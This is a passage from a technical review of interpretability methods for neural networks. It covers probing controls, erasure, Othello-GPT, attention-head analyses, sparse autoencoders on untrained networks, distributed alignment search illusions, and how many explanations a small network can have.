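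That explanation also suggests a weakness in the method, because the control score is supposed to measure the probe alone but also depends on how easily the activations reveal the word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption for this reason. Its own probing method scored 74.5% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective probe in the study, although other tests had shown the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring instead the number of bits needed to describe the labels given the activations, which depends less on the probe's settings.

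Control tasks are still standard, and Barez and colleagues present them as the baseline for probes. The best recent ones control for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would work when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The paper therefore also trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 main probes did better than their controls.

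A selective probe shows that the information is in the activations, but not that later parts of the network use it.

### Erasing a property

One way to find out is to remove the information and see whether the model gets worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it relied on, then trained a new probe on what was left. For a single direction w of length 1, the removal step is

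h(new) = h − (w · h) w

They repeated this until a new probe could do at most one point better than always guessing the most common label. The repetition matters because a property may also be readable along directions the first probe did not use. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that ablating a single direction does not test necessity.

Removing hundreds of directions will damage a model whatever they represent, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. BERT's accuracy at predicting words was 94% before either change:

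| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could tell fairly well where phrases end, but erasing that information did not hurt the network's performance. Erasing part-of-speech information hurt performance far more than removing random directions did. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much erasing the property hurt performance, though six properties are too few to measure a correlation well.

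Erasing a property can also remove other information correlated with it. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct labels as an extra input and retrained its final step. For detailed parts of speech, accuracy recovered to 92.7%, so most of the damage came from losing that property. For grammatical dependencies, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, so the erasure had also removed other information.

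BERT may still use phrase boundaries despite the phrase result. The researchers erased them just before the model predicted a word, and earlier layers may already have used them. BERT could also see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid that word, as in BERT's training, erasing phrase ends lowered performance by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for erasing random directions. The method also removes only the information that a linear probe can find.

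### A board that researchers could edit

Othello-GPT is the best-known case in which an intervention confirmed a probe's reading. Researchers trained this small GPT-style model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that the model's moves are reliably legal, even though it receives only the list of moves so far. The model might have learned superficial patterns in lists of moves, or it might keep track of the board.

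*Emergent World Representations* (2022) reported that a nonlinear probe could read the state of an Othello board from the model's activations with high accuracy, while linear probes did poorly. The researchers then changed the activations to correspond to a different board, and the model's predictions changed to match. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) takes this as confirmation that the board representation has a causal role. The test is demanding because the rules of Othello determine which moves are legal on the new board, and random damage to the activations would be very unlikely to make the model predict those moves.

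A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explained why the linear probes had failed. The model records whether each disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. If the value along a direction is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", then it is +1 for a black disc on black's turn and −1 for the same disc on white's turn, so a linear probe cannot use this direction to identify black discs. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes worked well, and simple changes along their directions were enough to alter the model's moves. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a linear probe succeeded even on a version with one layer.

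A researcher who stopped at the first linear probes would have concluded that the board was missing or stored in a complicated form. A probe's failure is therefore weak evidence of either when the researcher may have chosen the wrong labels.

### Heads that drive a task and heads that represent it

Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Given "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", a model should answer "dirty". Researchers have looked for the attention heads responsible for this ability by intervention and by observation, and the two methods have identified almost entirely different heads.

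The intervention is activation patching. A researcher averages each head's output over prompts with real pairs of opposites, then runs the model on a prompt with mismatched pairs, such as "house → cold, eagle → small, clean →", and replaces one head's output with its average. The heads that most increase the probability of "dirty" are function-vector heads, and the sum of their average outputs is a function vector.

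The observational method, representational similarity analysis (RSA), compares a head's outputs on many pairs of prompts. Each head's score is the rank correlation between two quantities:

- the similarity of its outputs on prompts i and j
- 1 if the two prompts illustrate the same concept, and 0 if they do not

The prompts come in different formats, so a head scores highly only if its output depends more on the concept than on the format. The top-scoring heads are concept-vector heads.

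Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) compared the two methods in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, using four Llama and Qwen models and seven concepts, including opposites and past tenses. Each concept appeared in open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions. The two methods' top five heads did not overlap in any model, and their top 20 had at most four heads in common.

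Function vectors encoded both the concept and the format of the examples they were made from. In one test, the prompt contained examples of both opposites and translations into French, and ended with "salty →". Llama 3.1 70B was more likely to output the French translation. Adding a function vector for opposites made from open-ended English examples raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points, but one made from multiple-choice examples raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points. Concept vectors raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 points, regardless of the format of the examples.

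Amplifying the information in concept-vector heads can therefore influence the model. But patching these heads had little effect, and their vectors could not start a task that was absent from the prompt. Opiełka and colleagues suggest two explanations, both untested. The concept-vector heads may belong to a backup circuit, or they may recognise the task while the function-vector heads carry it out.

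### Heads that resemble the human brain

Neuroscientists compare artificial networks with brains in much the same way, and often take a close match as a sign that the two compute something in common. In September 2026, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) tested whether the matching parts of a model matter for its performance, in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*

People saw seven icons in an abstract pattern, such as AAABAAA, and chose the missing eighth, which here is B. Electrodes recorded their brain activity each time their eyes settled on an icon. The researchers used the signals from the front of the head to measure how different the brain's responses were for each pair of the eight patterns, which gave 28 numbers. Seventeen language models with 3 to 72 billion parameters did the same task with words or symbols in place of icons. Each head received three scores:

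- a brain score, for how closely the differences between its outputs matched those 28 numbers
- a concept score, for how consistently its output reflected the pattern across formats
- a patching score, for its estimated effect on the right answer

Brain and patching scores were almost unrelated. Their correlation averaged 0.017 and did not exceed 0.077 in any model. Brain and concept scores had an average correlation of 0.10, but the correlation was positive in the Llama models and negative in the instruction-tuned Qwen models.

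The researchers then removed heads in order of each score, setting their outputs to zero, and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing the same number of random heads:

| Heads removed first | Largest extra loss of accuracy | Share of heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Highest patching scores | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Highest concept scores | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Highest brain scores | 12.8 points | 24.5% |

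As expected, removing the heads with the largest estimated effect on the answer did the most damage. Removing the brain-like heads did far less, which is the more useful finding. The brain-like heads did have some role, since removing them was worse than removing random heads in 15 of the 17 models.

Many brain-like heads were either repetition heads, which attend to repeated symbols, or novelty heads, which attend to the symbol that appears only once, such as the B in AAABAAA. In all 17 models, novelty heads tended to attend where people looked. Yet removing them usually did less damage than removing random heads. Removing 800 novelty heads from Llama 3.1 70B lowered its score from 71.5% to 63.5%, whereas removing 800 random heads typically lowered it to below 50%. In five of the eight patterns, the symbol that appears once is also the answer, so someone looking only at where these heads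 attend could easily think they were solving the problem.

Repetition heads seemed more likely to matter, because heads with that pattern also tended to have high concept scores. Removing 130 of them from Llama 3.1 70B lowered its accuracy on the task from 70.5% to 65%. Even after this, a classifier could still identify the pattern every time from the outputs of later concept heads.

The classifier was not a sensitive measure, though. It also scored 100% after the researchers removed 130 novelty heads from similar layers, which lowered the model's own score by 15 points. A finer measure, the similarity of the concept heads' representations across formats, fell by 0.06 when they removed the novelty heads but rose slightly when they removed the repetition heads. This supports the claim that repetition heads do not supply the representation of the pattern.

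The 15-point loss is some evidence against the view that novelty heads contribute little, but it may be due to the layers the heads are in. The random heads in the main experiment matched the others in number but not in layer, and Pinier and colleagues acknowledge that layer-matched controls are needed. Backup heads could also hide some contributions. The comparison with the brain uses only one task and one kind of brain signal, so it cannot show that other kinds of similarity to the brain would be equally poor guides.

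### Two results from October 2026

Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) found a similar disagreement within individual heads, in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* Five models had to copy a website's domain name or IP address from a record in the prompt. The researchers found heads that mattered for this, then ranked the separate numbers in each head's output. (They call these numbers neurons, although they are not MLP neurons.)

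Their causal ranking measured how much zeroing a number lowered the probability of the right answer. The correlational ranking measured how much the number revealed about whether the prompt was a network question or an ordinary one:

information gain = H(Y) − average of H(Y) once the number's range is known

Here Y is the type of prompt and H is uncertainty in bits. If the prompts are split evenly between two types, H(Y) is 1 bit, and a number that separates them perfectly has a gain of 1 bit.

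The two rankings put the same number first in only one of the five models. In three others, the top numbers were different but came from the same head, and in the fifth they came from different heads. The models may still use the numbers with the highest information gain. Kadir and colleagues think several numbers may carry overlapping copies of the same signal, in which case removing one would have little effect. The rankings also measure different things, so a number could help a model copy the right address without distinguishing a network question from a sum.

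Whether a model needs a component can also depend on how the model reaches its answer. In *Matching Object or Relation?*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma-4-26B two pictures labeled with the same made-up name. For example, both might contain objects in the order small, large, small. The model then had to decide which of two new pictures shared the name. One repeated the pattern with new objects, and the other repeated the objects without the pattern.

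The intact model always chose the picture with the matching pattern. Zeroing the three heads with the strongest effect in favour of that choice reduced the accuracy of its direct answers to 50%, which is chance. When the same damaged model wrote out its reasoning first, it scored 100% again. The three heads are therefore necessary for direct answers on this task, but the model can do the task without them if it writes out its reasoning first. Each score comes from only 60 judgements, but the drop from 100% to chance is too large to be noise. The study does not explain how written reasoning compensates for the missing heads.

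### Features that are used but hard to read

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and overlook information that a network relies on. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Representation biases* with a small network that answers two yes-or-no questions about the same input. One answer is a simple linear function of the input, and the other is a complicated nonlinear function. The network learned to answer both questions perfectly on new inputs. Its final layer reads both answers linearly from the layer before it, but in that earlier layer the simple function accounted for over 50% of the variance in the activations and the complicated one for only about 5%.

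Variance can be a poor guide to importance because later weights can amplify a weak signal. Suppose the easy feature moves the activations by 3 in either direction along one axis, and the hard feature moves them by 1 along another. Their variances are 9 and 1, so the easy feature accounts for 90% of the total. If the output layer gives the hard feature a weight three times as large, the two features influence the output equally.

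Many methods nevertheless pick out whatever varies most. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions with the greatest variance, showed clear clusters for the easy feature and almost nothing for the hard one. Under RSA, a network trained on both questions looked very similar to one trained only on the easy question. This also affects how we should interpret concept-vector heads, which RSA picks out because their output varies mainly with the concept. Function-vector heads also encode the concept within any one format, but their outputs vary more with the format, so a low RSA score does not mean that the concept is absent.

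Lampinen and colleagues attribute the imbalance partly to the order in which networks learn features. Networks usually learn easy features first, and training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. Networks can also represent a nonlinear feature in several ways. To detect that exactly one of two inputs is on, a network could use one unit for "only the first" and another for "only the second". It could also use one unit for "at least one" and subtract the output of another for "both". Two networks that compute the same thing may therefore have quite different activations.

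A system can use information without storing it in a readable form. Homomorphic encryption, an extreme example, lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, so the computer uses information that no simple probe could read. The technique is too slow for many practical purposes, and Lampinen and colleagues think similar constraints may push neural networks towards simpler representations.

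Interventions only partly solve this problem, because researchers can intervene only on features they have already found. In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 70B to name things from descriptions and looked for a subspace whose structure persisted across the middle and late layers. When they corrupted the description, restoring this subspace alone recovered up to 98% of the lost performance (measured by the log-probability of the right word), far more than restoring a random subspace of the same size. The model clearly uses the information in this subspace. But removing it did not eliminate the model's ability to name things, which suggests that the model has other ways to do the task. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours linear, high-variance structure and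 could miss information in other forms.

### When a probe is enough

Probes have an advantage over methods that look for variance because they are trained on labels for the feature being sought. In the network with an easy and a hard feature, the final layer reads the hard feature linearly, so a linear probe trained on the right labels could read it too, but it is hard to know which labels to try.

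A successful probe with good controls shows that the information is still present at a certain point in the network and that a simple classifier can extract it. This finding is often useful, and it gives researchers something specific to test. Researchers used probes to decide how to edit the board in the Othello experiments, and they use them in erasure to decide what to remove. Elazar and colleagues add that if a probe does no better than chance, the model cannot use the information. This holds only if the probe can extract everything that the rest of the network can, and a linear probe often cannot.

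Reading information from a component is not enough to support claims about why a model gave an answer, or what would happen without the component. It can be enough for monitoring, which aims to detect that something is present. Kadir and colleagues trained detectors on the outputs of whole heads to recognise when a model was retrieving network information. Without retraining, the detectors recognised all 500 records from an independent source in all five models. Causal importance was a poor guide to what would make a good detector. Detectors that used only the most causally important number did worse than chance on the new data in three of the five models.

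A monitor does need tests for shortcuts. Detectors trained on each model's 20 most important heads scored almost perfectly on held-out examples, but they also flagged every retrieval question that came with no record to retrieve from. Using a more selective set of heads fixed this in the three Qwen models but not in the two Gemma models. In a small trial with more natural prompts, the detectors flagged all 25 cases they should have caught, but also 13 of the 25 they should have ignored.

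## Does the test find structure in the network or supply it?

Interventions are stronger evidence than probes, but many of them depend on trained components. An SAE learns its directions, and distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the rotation that determines what is swapped. Both are trained to score well, so a good score could come from the learned directions or rotation rather than from the network.

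Researchers can check this by running the same test where the structure cannot exist. For example, a network with random weights has not learned to track grammatical number or carry out an algorithm. If a method gives much the same result for that network, the result is weak evidence about the trained one. Researchers can also fix part of a dictionary at random values, or make artificial activations whose true features they know.

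### Dictionaries for untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on the open Pythia language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. In some copies, each random matrix had the same average and spread as the trained one. Another copy was the model before its first training step. As a further control, they fed the trained model noise by giving each token a new random embedding every time it appeared.

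To score the features by automated interpretability, a language model described each feature from texts that activate it, then used the description to judge whether the tokens marked in other texts also activate it. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the scores for noise were close to chance. Trained and random weights were easier to tell apart in smaller models.

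The text itself may explain how a network that has learned nothing can have interpretable features. Most words and topics are absent from any given passage, so the embeddings may already combine a few active features out of many. Suppose an embedding is x = Dz, where z lists the features and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The features in z are unchanged and now lie along the columns of WD, where an SAE can find them. In toy experiments, random networks also seemed to make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more.

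A feature that responds to the word "Tuesday" could therefore be easy to interpret even if the network has learned nothing. To look for more abstract features, the researchers used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose through the layers of the trained models, as we would expect if later features are more abstract, but not in the random ones. The interpretability score did not capture this difference.

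Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar comparison on one layer of Pythia-1B, with partly contrary results. SAEs for the trained model did clearly better than those for the untrained model at picking out labelled concepts. They also did better at removing an unwanted association from a classifier, such as one between gender and profession, but only slightly better on automated interpretability. The interpretability test involved predicting which texts would activate a feature, not which tokens, and this may account for some of the disagreement. SAEs for the untrained model scored better on one test of whether concepts have separate features, but the researchers warn against reading much into this because the classifiers used in the test were less accurate for that model to begin with.

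A classifier that read the activations directly, without an SAE, identified the labelled concepts 94% of the time in the trained model and 84% of the time in the untrained one. Most of the information needed for these tasks is apparently in the words, and training adds about 10 percentage points. So even a test that distinguishes the trained network from the untrained one can give a high score for structure that was already in the text.

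### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues tested the dictionary instead of the network. Their synthetic activations had shown that an SAE can reconstruct activations well and still miss most of the true directions. Nobody knows the true directions in a real model, so there they compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted kinds:

- **Frozen decoder:** each feature's direction stays at its random starting value.
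- **Frozen encoder:** the weights that determine when a feature is active stay random, and training sets only each feature's threshold and direction.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its starting value must stay at 0.8 or above (within 37 degrees).

If good scores required learned features, the restricted SAEs should have done much worse. On a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, the best of them scored 0.87 for automated interpretability, against 0.90 for a fully trained SAE. The table shows results for one SAE design on three other measures:

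| SAE | Variation explained | Probing with one feature | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probing test picks the one feature that best separates, say, positive reviews from negative ones, then classifies new reviews with that feature alone. Guessing would score 0.50. An SAE with random directions scored within 0.03 of the trained one. Each SAE had 73,728 features, and Korznikov and colleagues point out that some of them are bound to line up with a concept by chance.

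The editing test changes some feature values for a word such as "Paris". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The score averages success at making the change and success at leaving other facts alone. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, because it would fail at the first and fully succeed at the second. The trained SAE scored 0.22 above this baseline, the one with a frozen encoder 0.14 and the one with a frozen decoder only 0.05. At the two other layers tested, one in Gemma and one in Llama, even the trained SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53, so little can be concluded from the close results there.

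Only the soft-frozen SAE matched the trained one at editing, and it could still learn a good deal. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can have a similarity of up to 0.6 to another direction orthogonal to the start, whereas two random directions in this layer's 2,304 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a restricted direction has almost no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 to a given true feature, but it may be useful without being that close. The editing result is therefore weaker evidence against SAEs than the probing result.

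Training the whole SAE did help. Over repeated runs, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variation explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

A defender of SAEs could argue that features are meaningful in groups, even if single features are not. When the classifiers could use five features instead of one, the trained SAEs outperformed the best restricted SAEs by 3% to 8%. This result partly supports the defence, but it would not justify the usual practice of labelling and changing features one at a time.

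On synthetic data, TopK, which allows only a fixed number of features to be active, recovered far more of the true directions than the other designs. Korznikov and colleagues think the hard limit left training less room to find alternative solutions. TopK also did best on a separate synthetic benchmark with correlated features. On real activations, however, its restricted versions scored about as well as the trained one, and the researchers conclude that its earlier success was an artefact of the simplified data. But if these tests cannot distinguish learned features from random ones, similar scores don't show that TopK failed to find the true features. We don't know whether its advantage carries over to real models.

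### Maps that can fit any algorithm

DAS limits its alignment map to a rotation. Sutter and colleagues proved that without such a limit, some map will match any algorithm for a task to any network that meets five conditions:

1. The possible inputs can be put in a list, as all finite texts can.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
3. In every layer, some set of activations would produce each possible output.
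4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answers.

The second condition means the activations identify the input. A flexible enough map can therefore recover the input, calculate the value of any variable in the algorithm, and put that value in its own coordinate. The other coordinates can record the input.

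In the hierarchical equality task, the answer is true if both pairs of objects match or neither does. If the base input is (A, A, B, C) and a researcher swaps in the value "the left pair does not match" from another input, the correct answer changes from false to true. The map must translate the new value and the record of (A, A, B, C) back into activations. It can produce any activations that make the network output "true", and the third condition guarantees that some exist. The swap succeeds, but the map has compared the pairs, and the network may never have compared them separately.

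The proof shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train one, using small reversible networks as flexible maps. On hierarchical equality, rotations did much worse in the third layer than in the first, as Geiger and colleagues had found, but flexible maps scored almost perfectly in every layer. The conclusion that the first layer holds the two relations therefore depends on assuming that the network stores them linearly. In a network with random weights, flexible maps still reached an IIA (the share of swaps with the predicted result) of over 80%. But for an algorithm that stores the first object, IIA stayed at about 50%, probably because the maps were too small.

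For language models, the task was to name the indirect object, and the proposed algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether two names appeared in the order ABAB or ABBA. Flexible maps reached an IIA of 100% on untrained Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. These models could not do the task, so the result goes further than the theorem, which assumes a network that can do it.

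A flexible map with eight layers scored almost perfectly throughout the largest model's training, and even before it, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. The linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's own accuracy, as a measure of what the model has learned should, and approached 100% only at the end. But the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model did, so it may have supplied part of the answer. Sutter and colleagues say their results incline them to favour linear representations, but that they cannot justify this intuition formally.

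The main reply to the theorem is that a map may exist but be impossible to learn from limited data, and may not work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues agree, and call their construction an extreme form of overfitting. Their flexible maps worked on new sentences, but failed when the test used names that had not appeared in training. A map that captured a variable for the order of the names should work with any names. Besides being new, the test inputs therefore need to differ from the training inputs in a way that the proposed algorithm treats as irrelevant.

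### Dormant pathways

Restricting the map to a rotation does not remove the problem. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) argues that swapping a subspace can change the output through a pathway the network does not normally use.

Suppose a component outputs two numbers, a and b. The value of a is 1 when the subject is singular and −1 when it is plural, but later layers don't use it. Later layers would make "has" more likely if b were positive and "have" more likely if b were negative, but b is always 0. The component therefore has no effect on the verb in real sentences.

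Now suppose DAS learns the diagonal direction v = (0.71, 0.71). The source sentence is singular, with activations (1, 0), and the base is plural, with activations (−1, 0). Their readings along v are 0.71 and −0.71, a difference of 1.41, so the swap gives

(−1, 0) + 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) = (0, 1)

The second number is now 1, and the model shifts towards "has", as predicted. A swap in the other direction gives (0, −1) and shifts it towards "have". Other swaps on the same two sentences have no effect:

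| What the researcher swaps | a and b afterwards | Effect on the verb |
|---|---|---|
| a only | 1 and 0 | None |
| b only | −1 and 0 | None |
| Both a and b | 1 and 0 | None |
| The diagonal direction | 0 and 1 | Towards "has" |

The diagonal works because a varies with the grammatical number and b can influence the output. Neither does both.

MLP layers allow many such combinations, because a layer with four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions must have many directions that don't affect the stream. On the indirect object task, DAS found a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to hold the position of a name, although that layer contributes almost nothing to the known circuit. Makelov and colleagues also used DAS to find another direction for the same information, and further experiments on the mechanism supported that one. They think directions in the residual stream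 are less likely to be misleading.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed DAS, object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces.

A second small network shows why the definition can be too broad. Let two units both copy an input x, and let the output be the first minus the second:

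h1 = x, h2 = x, output = h1 − h2

By the definition, h1 is an illusion, although it seems natural to say that h1 holds x and raises the output while h2 holds x and lowers it. Swapping h1 alone changes the output, but swapping both units does not. The direction of h1 is a mixture of the sum h1 + h2, which varies with x but has no effect on the output, and the difference h1 − h2, which affects the output but never varies. Apart from scale, this network is the previous one rotated by 45 degrees.

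So a researcher cannot tell from the geometry alone whether a component has two mechanisms that cancel out or one unused pathway. Cancellation does occur in real models, where some heads raise a name's score and others lower it. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that their cases can be described this way, but they find it implausible that almost every MLP layer between two communicating components would contain a pair of mechanisms that cancel exactly. If swapping a whole component doesn't change the output but swapping one direction inside it does, the researcher needs separate evidence to conclude that the component contains two opposing mechanisms.

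### Activations that never occur naturally

The diagonal swap set b to 1, although b is 0 on every real sentence. Grant, Han and colleagues (November 2025) argue in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that interventions often push activations outside their normal range like this.

Combining parts of two normal sets of activations can produce an abnormal one. Suppose a model's activations for some class always lie within a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre. This can happen with almost any shape except a box lined up with the axes.

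Grant and colleagues tested three common methods: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction, and swapping subspaces with Boundless DAS. All three moved the activations further from their normal distribution than ordinary variation would. Some experiments make larger changes. For example, Lindsey and colleagues multiplied some feature values by up to 15 when they swapped Texas for California in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

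An abnormal activation can be harmless. Later layers may ignore the difference, or they may respond only to whether a number is positive, in which case its exact size doesn't matter. In other cases it can produce the predicted output for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues give an example with three hidden units, where the network chooses class A if their total is above zero and class B otherwise. To turn B into A, a researcher adds the average difference between the two classes to the activations that feed these units:

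| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example of A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Second example of A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Either example of B | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First example of B, after the change | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second example of B, after the change | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both changes succeed, but the first works entirely through unit 3, which is never active on a natural input. Someone who looked only at the outputs would count the first change as evidence about how the network recognises A. Activating unit 3 can also have effects that don't show up straight away. In an extended version of the example, the altered network still answers A in some contexts but switches to a third class in others.

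Their partial remedy adds a second goal to the training of the map:

loss = DAS loss + ε × CL loss

CL stands for "counterfactual latent". If a swap should leave a model with the month October and the number two, the researcher averages the activations from real questions that contain both values. The CL loss penalises the distance between the swapped activations and this average, and the constant ε sets the weight of this penalty.

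In a language model with 7 billion parameters, small values of ε reduced the activations' distance from their normal range without lowering IIA. In a synthetic task with ten classes, the CL loss alone cut this distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and IIA stayed above 99%. The maps also worked better on groups of classes left out of training. Across these experiments, the distance during training accounted for 73% of the variation in how well a map transferred.

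That is encouraging, but the evidence on transfer comes only from simple synthetic tasks. Grant and colleagues say that smaller changes make hidden pathways less likely but don't rule them out, and that they have no general way to tell harmful changes from harmless ones. The proposed algorithm also determines which activations the researcher averages for the CL loss, so the hypothesis can also shape the map through this loss. A map trained with the CL loss still needs testing on an untrained network.

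### Controls for a convincing study

The right controls depend on the claim, but a study that trains a dictionary or a map would be much more convincing with most of these:

- **An untrained network.** The researcher trains a new dictionary or map on a random network with the same architecture and a similar spread of weights. The difference between the two scores matters more than either score alone, as with control tasks for probes.
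- **Random parts.** For an SAE, Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three restricted versions on the same data, repeating the runs, and comparing each measure separately.
- **A known answer.** The method should find structure that the researcher has built into synthetic data or a small network. Otherwise, a failure to find it in a real model means little.
- **A floor and a ceiling.** On the editing test, the floor is about 0.5, and Karvonen and colleagues got 0.87 from a rotation trained directly for the task. An SAE's score of 0.72 is easier to judge between those two numbers.
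- **New kinds of input.** The test should change names, objects or wording that the hypothesis says are irrelevant, and a simpler map should be preferred if it predicts the results equally well.
- **The whole component.** The researcher swaps all of a component's activations as well as the chosen subspace, and explains any case where the smaller swap has the larger effect.
- **The normal range.** The study reports how far each intervention moves the activations from those on real inputs, checks whether normally silent units become active, and repeats the intervention in other contexts.

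Passing one of these tests does not make up for failing another. A map could score at chance on an untrained network and still work through a dormant pathway in the trained one, because random weights may not contain that pathway. A swap could also stay within the normal range while the map supplied the answer. The untrained network is usually the easiest place to start, since it needs no new labels and runs on the same code.

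## Is there one correct mapping or many?

More than one mapping can pass all of these controls. In statistics, a model's parameters are identifiable if the data can determine them uniquely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues call an explanation of a network's behaviour identifiable if it is the only one that passes the accepted tests.

Two different explanations can both be right. For example, one may describe verb agreement in terms of attention heads and another in terms of neurons. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible only if they explain the same behaviour at the same level of detail but describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

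Researchers who start by looking for a circuit may find several that reproduce the behaviour, and even a single circuit may have several interpretations, each giving its units different functions. Researchers who start with an algorithm may also find more than one answer, because several algorithms may match the network, or one algorithm may match it in several places.

### Counting every explanation of a small network

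Méloux and colleagues found all four problems in a network small enough to check thoroughly. They trained it on XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. A network could compute XOR from simpler logic gates in several ways, such as:

(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

The researchers ran every possible circuit by itself and kept those that always gave the right answer. For each one, they listed every way to assign logic gates to its units so that the gates fitted the activations. Then, for each of two candidate algorithms, they searched for groups of units where every swap had the effect the algorithm predicted (an IIA of 1).

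| What may not be unique | What they found |
|---|---|
| The circuit | 85 circuits that always gave the right answer |
| The reading of a circuit | 535.8 consistent readings per circuit, on average |
| The algorithm | Both candidates matched the network perfectly |
| The location of an algorithm | 159 perfect mappings for the two candidates |

The 159 mappings exclude any that only restate part of another. These mappings and the circuit readings together give more than 45,000 explanations of a network with six hidden units.

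One unit can have two readings. Suppose its activation is 0.1 when both of its inputs are false, 0.5 when one is true and 0.9 when both are true. If we count any activation above 0.3 as true, the unit computes "or", but with a threshold of 0.7 it computes "and".

Some of the rival readings hardly differ. For another XOR network, the researchers listed all 24 readings of one circuit. Two of these disagree only about a unit that receives "not both" and "neither" as inputs. In one reading it computes "or", and in the other it copies "not both". The results are always the same, because "not both" is true whenever "neither" is. The totals therefore exaggerate the number of substantially different explanations, although the search also missed readings that spread one gate over several units. The causal test was more selective about algorithms, since only 4 of 56 formulas for XOR had a perfect mapping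 in this network.

### Larger networks and more tasks

Larger networks had many more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues increased the size of each hidden layer from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings grew from 38 to 910,000, and that of mappings for algorithms grew from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

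The researchers also trained networks of a fixed size to compute several logic gates at once. The number of explanations per gate fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, with no clear change after that. This may be because a network with less spare capacity has fewer ways to compute each answer.

Language models are far larger than these networks but do far more tasks, so the two trends have opposite implications for them. The researchers also tested a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers can be combined with any of these, so the whole network has at least 3,209 valid circuits if it has any. But this is only one easy task, and those last hidden layers had only three units each.

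### Rival groups of neurons

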